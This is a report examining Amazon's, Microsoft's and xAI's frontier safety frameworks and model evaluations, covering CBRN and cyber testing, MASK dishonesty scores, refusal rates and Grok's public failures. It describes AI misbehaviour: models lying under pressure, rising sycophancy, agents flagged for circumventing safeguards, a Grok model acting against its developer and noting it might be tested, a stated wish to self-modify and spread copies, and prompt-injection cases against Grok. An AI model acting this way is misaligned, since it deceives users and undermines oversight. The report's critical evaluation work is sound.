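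A pass mark could have made a difference on the virology test. Both newer models beat the 22.1% average of expert virologists. Krishna and colleagues cite that average to show how hard the test is, but don't discuss the implications of Nova 2.0 Lite's higher score. The score doesn't make the model a better virologist, since the test involves no laboratory work. But the first draft of xAI's framework used 15% as its example of a limit, and both models scored about twice that.

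### Nemesys's 120 questions about biology

For Nova Premier, Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three experts scored each response blind, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, completeness and safety.

Of the 120 prompts, the model refused 17%, partly deflected 18%, and answered the remaining 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that the experts had put about 72 prompts in that category. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness, and 4.2 for risk, where a lower risk score is safer.

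Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Premier gave accurate answers that an attacker would need, but the attacker would also need other things, such as materials and practical skill. Premier passed because nobody had shown that a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon with its help.

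This was a weak basis for a pass. Nemesys called its own analysis limited and exploratory, and Krishna and colleagues describe no comparison group, so it wasn't an uplift study in the usual sense. Some of the 78 answers might be in any textbook, and others might have saved an attacker months of work. The average risk score also doesn't help much, because one very dangerous answer could matter more than dozens of harmless ones.

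The experts also looked only at biology. Amazon's evidence on chemical weapons came from a multiple-choice test, and the company had very little evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Nearly 800 participants and one unwelcome result

Nemesys ran a much larger study for Nova 2.0 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans for radiological weapons. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related topics.

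This is the best evidence so far that Amazon's testing can change what the company does. The model was below the threshold, so the framework probably didn't require a response, but Amazon acted anyway. It also published a result it could have left out.

The published account is too short for outsiders to judge how serious the problem was. Krishna and colleagues give no scores, and they don't describe the participants' training, how long they worked or what tools the comparison group had. They also don't report repeating the study with the new filters, so it is unclear how much the filters helped. The same finding might have led to a high rating at Microsoft.

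The result also raises a question about Nova Premier, which scored almost the same as Nova 2.0 Lite on the biology tests. Nemesys had not examined Premier's help with radiological weapons, and Krishna and colleagues don't mention going back to test it or extending the new filters to it. Amazon may have done both, but it should have said so.

### How much a null result can prove

Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the risk threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. How reassuring this is depends partly on how many people took part in each comparison. If Nemesys split 800 people evenly among the four types of weapon and gave half of each group the model, each comparison would have 100 people with the model and 100 without. If the model doubled the share who succeeded at a task from 10% to 20%, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about half the time.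 To detect it 80% of the time, Nemesys would need about 200 people with the model and 200 without.

Rare successes are even harder to rule out. If none of 100 people using the model completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate might be acceptable for a minor harm, but a commercial model can have a very large number of users.

Researchers can learn more from a null result if they decide in advance how much uplift would be unacceptable and recruit enough people to rule it out. Amazon doesn't report doing this.

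### Cyberattacks

Cybench has 40 challenges, so the percentages in the table represent very few successes. Without guidance, Nova Pro and Nova Premier each solved one challenge and Nova 2.0 Lite solved four. With guidance, they solved three, three and six. Krishna and colleagues call this gain of three challenges a 7.5% improvement, but it is better described as 7.5 percentage points, since Nova 2.0 Lite solved four times as many challenges as the older models without guidance and twice as many with it. It was still a weak attacker, and most of its progress was on the easier challenges.

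Amazon's security staff also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that would escape detection, and they gave it old versions of open-source programs to see whether it could find flaws that developers had since fixed. The second test is a sensible substitute for searching for unknown flaws because the testers can check the answers, but it may overstate a model's ability if the training data included information about the fixes. Amazon concluded that Premier was safe but did not publish the number of successes for either test.

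Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite on Hack The Box, a training platform with simulated company networks. It chose private challenges so that the model could not have seen the solutions. The model first worked alone, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally with a person. The last stage was the most relevant because Amazon's threshold concerns what a moderately skilled person could do with the model. Amazon reports only a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, within 10% of a human baseline, but doesn't describe the people used for that baseline.

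### Safeguards left on during testing

At least some of Nova Premier's tests fell short of the "maximal capability evaluation" that Amazon's framework calls for, because the model's safeguards were on. In one Cybench challenge, the model worked out how to attack a Python program, but a content filter stopped it before it produced the final code. Krishna and colleagues treat this as a failure by the model, so the result partly reflects the filter and not only the model's ability.

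They explain several other failures in a similar way. In some cryptographic puzzles, Premier described the right strategy but didn't carry it out, which they attribute more to its safety training than to a lack of technical knowledge. They present this as reassuring, but if they are right, Premier was more capable than its score suggests, and an attacker who got around its training could do more with it. Amazon could have checked whether safety training or a lack of ability caused the failures by running the same challenges on a version without filters or refusal training.

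METR noticed the problem too when it learned that filters had been active in some of Premier's simulated research scenarios, and it recommended repeating certain tests with the safeguards off. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave METR information to help rule out that poor elicitation had hidden much of the model's ability. METR wrote that this increased its confidence in the results on AI research. Krishna and colleagues don't say whether the filters were off in the other tests. But they credit Amazon's existing safety systems for the good results on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which suggests that participants in the Nemesys study used the model with its safeguards on.

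### Automated AI research

Both models fell far short of Amazon's threshold for AI research, which requires a model to replace human researchers completely. Amazon tested them on RE-Bench, a set of realistic machine-learning engineering tasks. In one task, the AI has to repair a partly corrupted language model. Nova Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages but submitted a version that didn't run. Nova 2.0 Lite tried to copy in replacement weights of the wrong size and failed. It did better when asked to speed up a training program, eventually finding a valid solution by trial and error.

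METR re-scored Premier's work on six tasks and found that every solution either didn't run or was materially worse than a reference solution. It judged that better prompts or modest fine-tuning probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Exact pass marks matter much less here, because a model that can't reliably finish one engineering task clearly can't run a research programme.

METR's review is still no substitute for independent testing. For Nova 2.0 Lite, METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon gave it. It could catch Amazon misreading a result, but it was less likely to notice that Amazon hadn't run a useful test. METR had also given feedback during the drafting of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, so it was applying a threshold it may have influenced.

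Amazon also tested Nova Premier's behavior in 100 simulations in which several copies of the model cooperated or competed on a complex research goal. Other AI models looked for problems such as unsafe use of tools or attempts to get around safeguards, and flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. At least one problem came up in 56% of the scenarios with Premier and 33% of those with Nova Pro.

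Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's more complex interactions and write that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. But Amazon has no threshold for this kind of behaviour. Its limit on AI research concerns how much a model can do, so a model could ignore its instructions in every simulation and still pass. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, and METR saw no sabotage or strategic deception in the logs it reviewed. Even so, the rate nearly doubled from one model to the next, and Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite doesn't mention running the simulations again.

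### Nova models without a report

Nova 2.0 Lite is one of four models in Amazon's Nova 2 family. The others are Nova 2 Pro, Nova 2 Omni and the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, and none of them has a known safety report comparable to Lite's. Nova 2 Pro is the most important omission, because a larger model is more likely to reach a threshold than a smaller one.

Amazon may not have broken a promise. In January 2026 it committed to publishing reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available", so it could wait while a model was open only to selected customers. But if its framework's commitment to publish information at launch meant the safety report, Amazon was late with Nova 2.0 Lite. The model launched on 2 December 2025, and the report is dated 27 January 2026, eight weeks later. Amazon also publishes shorter service cards, and could argue that one of these was enough.

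Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents that operate other software, runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues consider their results indicative of how that version would perform too. This is plausible for knowledge of chemistry or biology but less safe to assume for cyberattacks, because training a model to carry out long series of actions could help it finish the attacks that the original model left incomplete.

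### Ergo

Amazon is not known to have published a safety report on Ergo under its framework either. It released the model on 1 December 2026, so a report may still follow. Amazon could add filters to Nova 2.0 Lite after launch, but it can't recall Ergo's weights once people have downloaded them. The tests therefore need to be finished, and preferably public, before release.

Amazon's case for the Nova models also wouldn't apply to Ergo. Amazon judged Nova 2.0 Lite safe partly because of content filters and monitoring, which don't protect downloaded copies of Ergo. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo* that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Ergo's licence forbids this but is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

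The model's size gives some protection. According to Cornelißen, even the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four to eight of the latest data-centre chips. Few people have such hardware at home, though a well-funded group could rent it.

The capability scores that Amazon published at launch are somewhat reassuring about AI research, because they suggest that Ergo is unlikely to replace Amazon's researchers. Ergo scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a public machine-learning benchmark, compared with 57.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, it scored 20.5, compared with 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo is much closer to the leading models at ordinary software engineering, so its ability to find and exploit software flaws is a more pressing question. No results comparable to Nova's are known for Ergo on cyberattacks or CBRN weapons.

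The availability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, doesn't by itself show that Ergo adds little danger. Kimi beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon listed, but Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal tests, which the company describes as the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform on real problems. If Amazon is right about those tests, Ergo could give attackers capabilities they don't already have.

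### Microsoft's missing results

Microsoft has published no known results from applying its framework to a Phi or MAI model. The missing information includes:

- which of these models Microsoft considers within the framework's scope
- how they scored in the screening of six general abilities, and whether any score led to a deeper assessment
- what rating Microsoft gave any model that it investigated further, before and after adding safeguards
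- whether outside experts tested a model or only reviewed Microsoft's results

Microsoft may have followed its framework and had no deeper assessment to report. The small Phi models probably took too little computation to train to be in scope, and the larger MAI models may have gone through the screening without raising concern. But outsiders can't tell whether this happened or Microsoft skipped the screening. Microsoft could settle the matter by adding a few lines to each model card with the date of the screening, the scores and the decision.

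Amazon is easier to criticise because it has published more. The 61% failure rate, the radiological result and the simulations all come from its own reports, whereas Microsoft has released nothing similar.

### Whether Amazon followed its framework

Amazon did much of what it had promised. It tested both Nova models in all three risk areas, consulted outsiders on two of those areas and published the results. Reports this detailed, with unflattering findings included, would be hard to produce without doing the work.

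Amazon's framework requires evaluation before deployment, but Krishna and colleagues don't date the tests. Amazon may have added the filters before launch, or customers may already have been using Nova 2.0 Lite when Nemesys discovered the radiological problem. The reports also don't name the executives who approved the release or describe the evidence they saw, although the framework requires senior leaders to take part in the decision.

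Amazon also claims more support from its reviewers than their findings justify. It writes in both reports that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. METR's conclusions concerned only automated AI research. Nemesys concluded that Premier hadn't crossed the biological threshold, but also that it routinely showed one of the abilities needed to cross it. No outside reviewer is known to have assessed either model's usefulness for cyberattacks.

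Amazon could fix much of this without revealing dangerous details. It could agree on pass marks with an outside reviewer before testing begins, publish the dates of the tests, and let reviewers describe their findings in their own words. It has already published METR's statement on Nova 2.0 Lite in full, but it summarized Nemesys's study of nearly 800 people itself, in a single paragraph.

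## xAI's test results against its own release criteria

From August 2025 to June 2026, xAI had two numerical criteria for releasing a model: that it lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, and that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI released two models that failed the MASK criterion in at least one mode, the first within about a week of the criteria taking effect. For biology and chemistry, xAI never published a result that outsiders could compare directly with the criterion, though the closest figures suggest that its models would have passed.

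### How MASK produces a dishonesty rate

According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), an answer in MASK counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent view when asked neutrally and explicitly contradicts it under pressure.

MASK has 1,000 questions. Suppose a model has no consistent view on 200 of them, evades 250, answers 120 honestly and contradicts itself on 430. Its dishonesty rate is 43%. It would still pass, even though it lied on more than half of the 800 questions where it had a consistent view.

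| Model and mode | Date of card | Version of MASK | Dishonesty rate | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | Original | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | Original | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | Original | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | Original | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | Original | 49% | Yes |
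| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | Original | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | Modified | 27% | Unclear |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 7 April 2026 | Not tested | – | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | "Rectified" | 0.67% | No limit in force |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | "Rectified" | 1.90% | No limit in force |

None of the four model cards from 2025 compares the result with the limit, so readers had to look up the limit in the framework. xAI published the limit and Grok 4's passing score on the same day, some weeks after the model's release. It must have known that Grok 4 would pass, although it had already proposed a 50% limit in its February draft.

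Grok 4.1 barely passed. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of situations that tempt a model to lie, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a score of 49% can't show that the true rate is below half. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing the model's lying, but Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 both with and without reasoning. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's wrong suggestion, rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. A company with a single lenient limit can release a model that is less honest than the last one and still meet its criterion.

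### The coding model

Grok Code Fast 1 failed by a wide margin, but xAI released it anyway. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says the model was meant for coding agents and xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the company concluded that the score did not "currently pose serious concerns". xAI also considered the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at every tested skill that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

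This reasoning has some merit, because xAI ran MASK on the model without the software that normally surrounds a coding agent, so the result doesn't directly measure how often the model lies while programming. A model that follows a dishonest marketing brief may still report accurately on its code.

But the framework has no exception for coding models. xAI set the limit for "system deployment" in general. It also wrote that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark, but for Grok Code Fast 1 it argued instead that the risk was small, and the framework has no exception for that. In the same card, xAI acknowledged that customers could use the model for general chat. The release clearly breached the criterion, and AI Lab Watch noted that xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach.

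Honesty also matters in a coding agent, which might claim to have fixed a bug or run a test when it hasn't. xAI later built a test for such false claims. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the share of accurate reports was 84% for Grok 4.5, higher than for the three rival models it lists. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test for a coding model, it could have changed the framework to set a limit on a test like this one.

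Another result in the card is arguably more worrying for a coding agent. In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers try to divert an agent from its task, for example to make it leak private data. They succeeded against Grok Code Fast 1 in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI nevertheless wrote that it observed "robustness to prompt injections", the same words it had used for Grok 4. The framework set no limit for this test.

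### Grok 4 Fast without reasoning

Grok 4 Fast can reason before it answers or skip that step to save time. It met xAI's criterion with reasoning but failed without it, lying on 63% of the questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) calls the difference interesting but doesn't explain why xAI released the faster mode despite its score. Customers who choose that mode get the version that failed, even if the criterion is read as applying to the model as a whole.

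xAI also tested a short added instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. It cut the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. The faster mode would therefore have failed even with the instruction.

xAI did not include the instruction in the model's standard setup. It recommended that developers add it themselves if truthfulness was particularly important to them. Its framework, however, stated that xAI "directly instructs its models to not deceive" users, and an earlier passage of the same card stated that Grok 4 Fast had this safeguard. This may have been an editing error, since much of the text comes from the Grok 4 card. Either way, xAI left a cheap and effective safeguard to its customers after writing in its framework that it applied the safeguard itself.

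### The modified and rectified tests

xAI changed the test before reporting its 2026 scores, which look far better. For Grok 4.20, it used "a modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification. It compared the new score of 27% with Grok 4's 43% and concluded that the new model was significantly more honest. The 43% is the figure from Grok 4's original card, so xAI probably didn't run Grok 4 on the modified test. Some of the improvement may be real, but readers can't tell how much from this comparison.

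The original MASK criterion was still in force in April 2026. A score of 27% on a similar test makes it likely that Grok 4.20 would have passed, but doesn't prove it. xAI also offered a mode in which several copies of the model work together, but didn't run MASK on it, explaining that the test requires changes to the instructions the copies need to cooperate. That is a reasonable technical difficulty, but xAI could have adapted the test, and it instead released the mode without showing that it met the criterion.

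For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI used a version called MASK-Rectified and explained the change. Answers no longer count as lies if the model is obviously playing a role and not stating a real belief. This corrects a weakness, because an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But many ordinary deceptions also involve a role. In the woolly mammoth question, for example, the model plays a role, but the tourist wants a true answer. Whether the rectified test counts a false answer to that question as a lie depends on how the graders interpret "obviously".

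The lying rate fell from 49% for Grok 4.1 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the new grading. xAI could settle this by scoring one model on all three versions of the test. The two rectified scores can be compared with each other, and Grok 4.6's lying rate was almost three times Grok 4.5's, though still low. SpaceXAI corrected the Grok 4.6 figure five days after the date of the card but didn't give the earlier number.

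In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI no longer treated the MASK score as a condition for release, calling it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". This is consistent with the June framework, which had dropped the limit.

### Biology and chemistry

The other criterion concerned how often xAI's models answered restricted questions. The card for Grok 4.1 comes closest to reporting this by giving the miss rates of the input filter, which checks a request before it reaches the model.

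| Type of request | Missed in ordinary use | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The model can still refuse a request that the filter misses, so the answer rate is the filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of missed requests that the model answers. In ordinary use, the answer rate for biology could therefore be at most 3%, below the 5% limit. Under attack, the model would have to refuse more than three quarters of the biology requests that the filter missed to stay below that limit.

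The 20% is therefore not a breach. xAI also didn't state that the questions in this table were the ones it had written with SecureBio for the criterion, and the criterion didn't specify whether the test should include attacks. That omission mattered because the filter missed almost seven times as many biology requests under attack, and people who want a biological weapon are the users most likely to attack it.

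In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI also admitted a mistake in its earlier tests of whether models refuse to help with serious crimes. The tests were supposed to cover six languages, but xAI had used only the English questions. Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast had all scored 0% for answering such requests without a jailbreak. Those scores don't measure how the models respond in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. When tested in all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests with reasoning and 5% without. Grok 4.20 later scored 0% on what xAI described as the multilingual test.

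The 2026 cards are more useful here because they contain results for the whole set of safeguards. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. These tests may use different questions from the old criterion, but both models would probably have met it. xAI removed the criterion in June, shortly before it published these results.

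### Why high virology scores are not breaches

In February 2025, xAI gave 15% as an example of a limit on Virology Capabilities Test scores. Every Grok model in these cards scored far above that.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Cybench, without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 60% | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28.7% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 54.5% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 61% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 54% | 53% |
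| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | – |

None of these scores broke a rule. The draft's 15% limit was only a placeholder, and it probably applied to scores with safeguards on, whereas xAI removed the safeguards for the tests in the table. The final framework had no limit for this test, though xAI planned to add limits for other benchmarks.

xAI did respond to the scores. It called biology the area of highest concern for Grok 4, noted that the model did much better than human experts, and added filters for biological and chemical weapons to all its products. This is how a capability threshold should work, except that xAI hadn't committed itself in advance to a score that would trigger the filters. It never added the further limits it had planned.

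### Agents and loss of control

The April card for Grok 4.20 contains xAI's most detailed evidence on loss of control. xAI used an automated auditing tool to put the model in invented situations and record how often it misbehaved. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for Grok 4. It did so mainly when it saw evidence of extreme wrongdoing, such as a plan to flood a village. In 9% of the audits, it wrote that it might be in a test. xAI acknowledged that a model could also suspect this without writing it down.

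When xAI asked the model what it would do without any duties or constraints, the model said it would modify itself, increase its intelligence and spread copies of itself. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model would act. In its February draft, xAI had proposed limits on how strongly a model could prefer to gain power or spread similar AIs. If xAI had kept that plan, readers could have compared a score with a limit instead of relying on this answer.

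Grok 4.20 did worse than earlier models as an agent. It carried out 30% of the explicitly malicious requests in the AgentHarm benchmark, compared with 14% for Grok 4. Attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. xAI linked a related weakness to the model following developers' instructions more closely, including instructions that encourage misuse.

The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 don't include AgentHarm, AgentDojo or the sabotage audit, although both models are built mainly for agentic work. xAI replaced them with other misuse tests, some of them demanding. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of requests in a standard set of jailbreaks and 1% in longer attacks. On StrongREJECT, a public test set, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. These results are good overall, but they measure whether users can get the model to misbehave, and xAI now publishes very little about whether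 it might misbehave on its own.

Grok 4.6 can also do some AI research. In five hours, an earlier version of the model tried 297 ways to speed up the software that runs it, and xAI now uses three of its changes. The gains were small, about 1.5% and 3.1% on two measures of speed. Amazon and Microsoft both treat automated AI research as a danger with its own threshold, whereas xAI presents this result as evidence that the model is useful.

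### The longer cards of 2026

The Grok 4.6 card is about 40 pages long, compared with about seven for Grok 4. More than half of it describes how well the model performs useful work, but the safety part is still fuller than in 2025. It compares most results with those of Grok 4.5, including several that got worse.

The Grok 4.5 card was less reliable at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's launch on 8 July, six days before the date on the card. In the card's first version, xAI compared Grok 4.5 with only two rivals at writing exploits for known software flaws. Grok 4.5 came top with 80.4%, and xAI gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of zero because it had refused the task. On 20 July, SpaceXAI made the comparison much fairer by replacing the zero with 78.1%, taken from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards, and adding two models that beat Grok 4.5.

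The revision also changed xAI's description of how it tested knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons. xAI first stated that safeguards were on, then that they were off, but the scores were identical in both versions. At least one description is probably wrong, and the revised card has no change log to explain the difference.

xAI claims that Grok 4.6's gains in cybersecurity were mostly in defence, and its figures broadly support this. The score for finding and fixing flaws in code rose from 49.4% to 58.7%, while the score for writing exploits rose only from 79.0% to 79.7%. But a model that can reproduce four in five known flaws is already useful to an attacker. In 2025 xAI justified its light safeguards against cyberattacks by comparing its models with human professionals, but the new cards contain no such comparison. On xAI's own test of safeguards, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9%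 of harmful or ambiguous requests, compared with 23% to 36% for the rival models, and refused none of the harmless ones.

### Outside tests

xAI gave outside evaluators access to several models, but most of their findings remain unpublished. For Grok 4.20, unnamed evaluators tested the model's refusals and looked for deception and scheming in an early version. xAI reports that they did this, but not what they found. For Grok 4.6, it writes that outsiders who had a version without restrictions "corroborated" its results on cyberattacks, again without names or scores. It is more open about radiological and nuclear weapons, where it credits the data company Scale AI with finding that Grok 4.6 handled 97.9% of requests correctly.

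The most informative outside test is from LatchBio, which builds benchmarks for AI in biology. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) summarises the results. LatchBio mixed routine biological work with 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research, so a model had to examine the material to tell the two kinds apart. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model tested that scored above 50% on both.

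xAI can fairly claim to have led this test. The result also means that Grok 4.6 didn't refuse about 41% of the disguised tasks, although it had refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in xAI's own tests. Failing to refuse a task doesn't mean completing it successfully, and the rivals struck a worse balance. But the gap shows how much a refusal rate depends on how well the testers hide the danger. A limit of 1 in 20 on plainly worded questions would have missed this weakness.

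xAI describes the risk of refusing legitimate biology as "equally serious" as the risk of helping an attacker. Its argument is that unnecessary refusals can delay the detection of an outbreak, which could also cost lives. This is a real cost, but a public-health laboratory can usually turn to another tool or apply for special access, whereas nobody can undo the release of a dangerous pathogen. xAI's view of the two risks would justify weaker safeguards than most biosecurity specialists would probably accept.

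Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September with what SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) calls "an entirely new safeguard stack". The model scored 62.4% on LatchBio's combined measure of refusals and routine work, compared with an average of 62.1% for Grok 4.6. If xAI calculated both figures the same way, the new safeguards barely changed that score. In a newer version of xAI's cybersecurity test, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky requests. The announcement doesn't include a MASK score.

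## Grok's releases and failures in public use

Most of Grok's public failures had little to do with weapons or loss of control, so xAI's framework hardly covered them. The chatbot praised Hitler and made sexualised images of real people, and a coding tool copied users' private files. These episodes are evidence of how carefully xAI checks a product before release and how well it responds to failures, but they don't show whether it set its thresholds in the right place.

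The main exception is the release of Grok 4, when xAI published nothing about the model's dangerous abilities for six weeks.

### Warnings before July 2025

In December 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger described several prompt injection flaws in Grok, which let an attacker insert instructions into text that the model reads. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Rehberger had reported the flaws to xAI and answered its questions for weeks, but the company closed every report as "Informational".

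Two months later, Fabian Stelzer, an X user, demonstrated a similar flaw in Grok 3, which searched X for relevant posts when answering questions. Stelzer published a post containing a made-up phrase and disguised instructions. When someone put the phrase in a question, Grok replied with a haiku praising an AI product. The haiku was harmless, but an attacker could have planted harmful instructions in the same way.

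Some time before July 2025, an xAI employee also made an unapproved change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a since-deleted post that the employee had thought the change would help. He added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

The lack of a second check on prompt changes also matters for severe risks, because xAI's August 2025 framework listed system prompts among the safeguards that make its models refuse dangerous requests. An employee acting alone could weaken that safeguard by mistake, although refusal training and filters would remain.

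### The antisemitic posts

In early July 2025, Grok 3 began posting antisemitic remarks on X, praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It blamed instructions in the system prompt, including one describing Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct.

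xAI publishes its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but in this case the published prompts misled people. Willison had read them and guessed that a different line was at fault, one that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The line that xAI later blamed had never appeared in the published versions. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process was clearly inadequate.

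The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt was the whole explanation. He argued that a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into racism, so xAI must have been less careful about the safety of the model itself. If he is right, the model was still vulnerable after xAI fixed the prompt. His argument is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving the same instructions to rival models.

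xAI's only framework at the time of the posts was its February draft, which dealt with catastrophic risks from future models and did not cover them. In August, about six weeks after the posts, xAI wrote that it had assessed its models in real-world settings and that they did not exhibit high levels of "concerning propensities". It was mainly referring to deception and flattery, so the statement may be accurate, but it is an odd description of a chatbot that had recently praised Hitler in public. xAI did not mention the episode in that passage.

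### Grok 4 without a model card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the same week. Artificial Analysis scored it 73 on the version of its index then in use, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both scored 70. xAI showed off the model's benchmark results in a livestream but published no model card. When Nolan asked whether one existed, the company didn't answer.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break from the best practices of other major developers. He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results meant more safeguards were needed. Marks works for a competitor, and Google and OpenAI had also released models before their model cards were ready. But most leading developers had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models, while xAI had never published a model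 card.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders couldn't judge how thorough the tests were.

xAI published the card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It supported Hendrycks's claim that xAI tested the model, though xAI may have run some of the tests after the launch. Because of the delay, the public didn't know for six weeks that Grok 4 did far better than human experts on questions about practical virology, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the filters for biological and chemical weapons had been working since the first day.

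Unlike the antisemitic posts, this episode concerned the risks the framework covered. In the draft, xAI said that it intended to test future models before release and that it "may publish" benchmark results for major new ones. However, the draft excluded models already in development in February, which may have included Grok 4. xAI had therefore left itself free to release one of the world's most capable models without publishing any safety results. The Seoul commitments were stricter, since the signatories had agreed to report publicly on what their models can do.

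xAI has become faster since then, and its card for Grok 4.5 followed the launch within a week.

Users also noticed strange behavior in Grok 4 almost at once. On controversial subjects, such as Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's opinions before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and had looked for the company's or Musk's view. When someone asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. By 15 July, xAI had instructed the model to rely on its own analysis and had published the new instructions. xAI responded quickly and openly, but testing the model with a few political questions before launch would probably have revealed the searches for Musk's opinions.

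### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025, xAI made Grok's image generation and editing tools available to all users, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. People soon used them to undress real women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images on X in ten days around the new year, about 23,000 of them depicting children. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O’Shei, 2026) takes these figures from Virginia's filing. The estimate comes from an advocacy group, and not every sexualised image is illegal, but even a tenth of that number would be a serious failure.

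xAI first restricted the tools to paying users, a change that Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". By 15 January, X had told Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Virginia alleges that users could still make them in Grok's separate app and website, and that Musk's companies were slow to block jailbreaks that users traded openly. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

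*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company, in its reply to the lawsuits, called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also reports the states' main argument, that weak safeguards were part of the product's design. Virginia points out that xAI advertised a "spicy mode". It also cites Grok's published system prompts, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "girl" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. xAI may have wanted to avoid refusing harmless requests about adults, but in an image editor such an instruction tells the model to ignore a warning sign. Publishing the prompts was useful here because outsiders could quote the instruction they objected to.

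xAI had plenty of warning. In May 2025, Dataconomy mentioned in its report on the late framework that Grok would undress photos of women when asked. Critics writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation add that more than thirty organisations had raised concerns about Grok's safety in a letter to the White House months before the scandal.

xAI revised its framework at the end of December, in the middle of the episode, but both the old and the new version were about catastrophes, not harms like these. The basic refusal policy in the August version did arguably apply, because a request for a sexual image of a real child shows clear intent to commit a serious crime in many countries.

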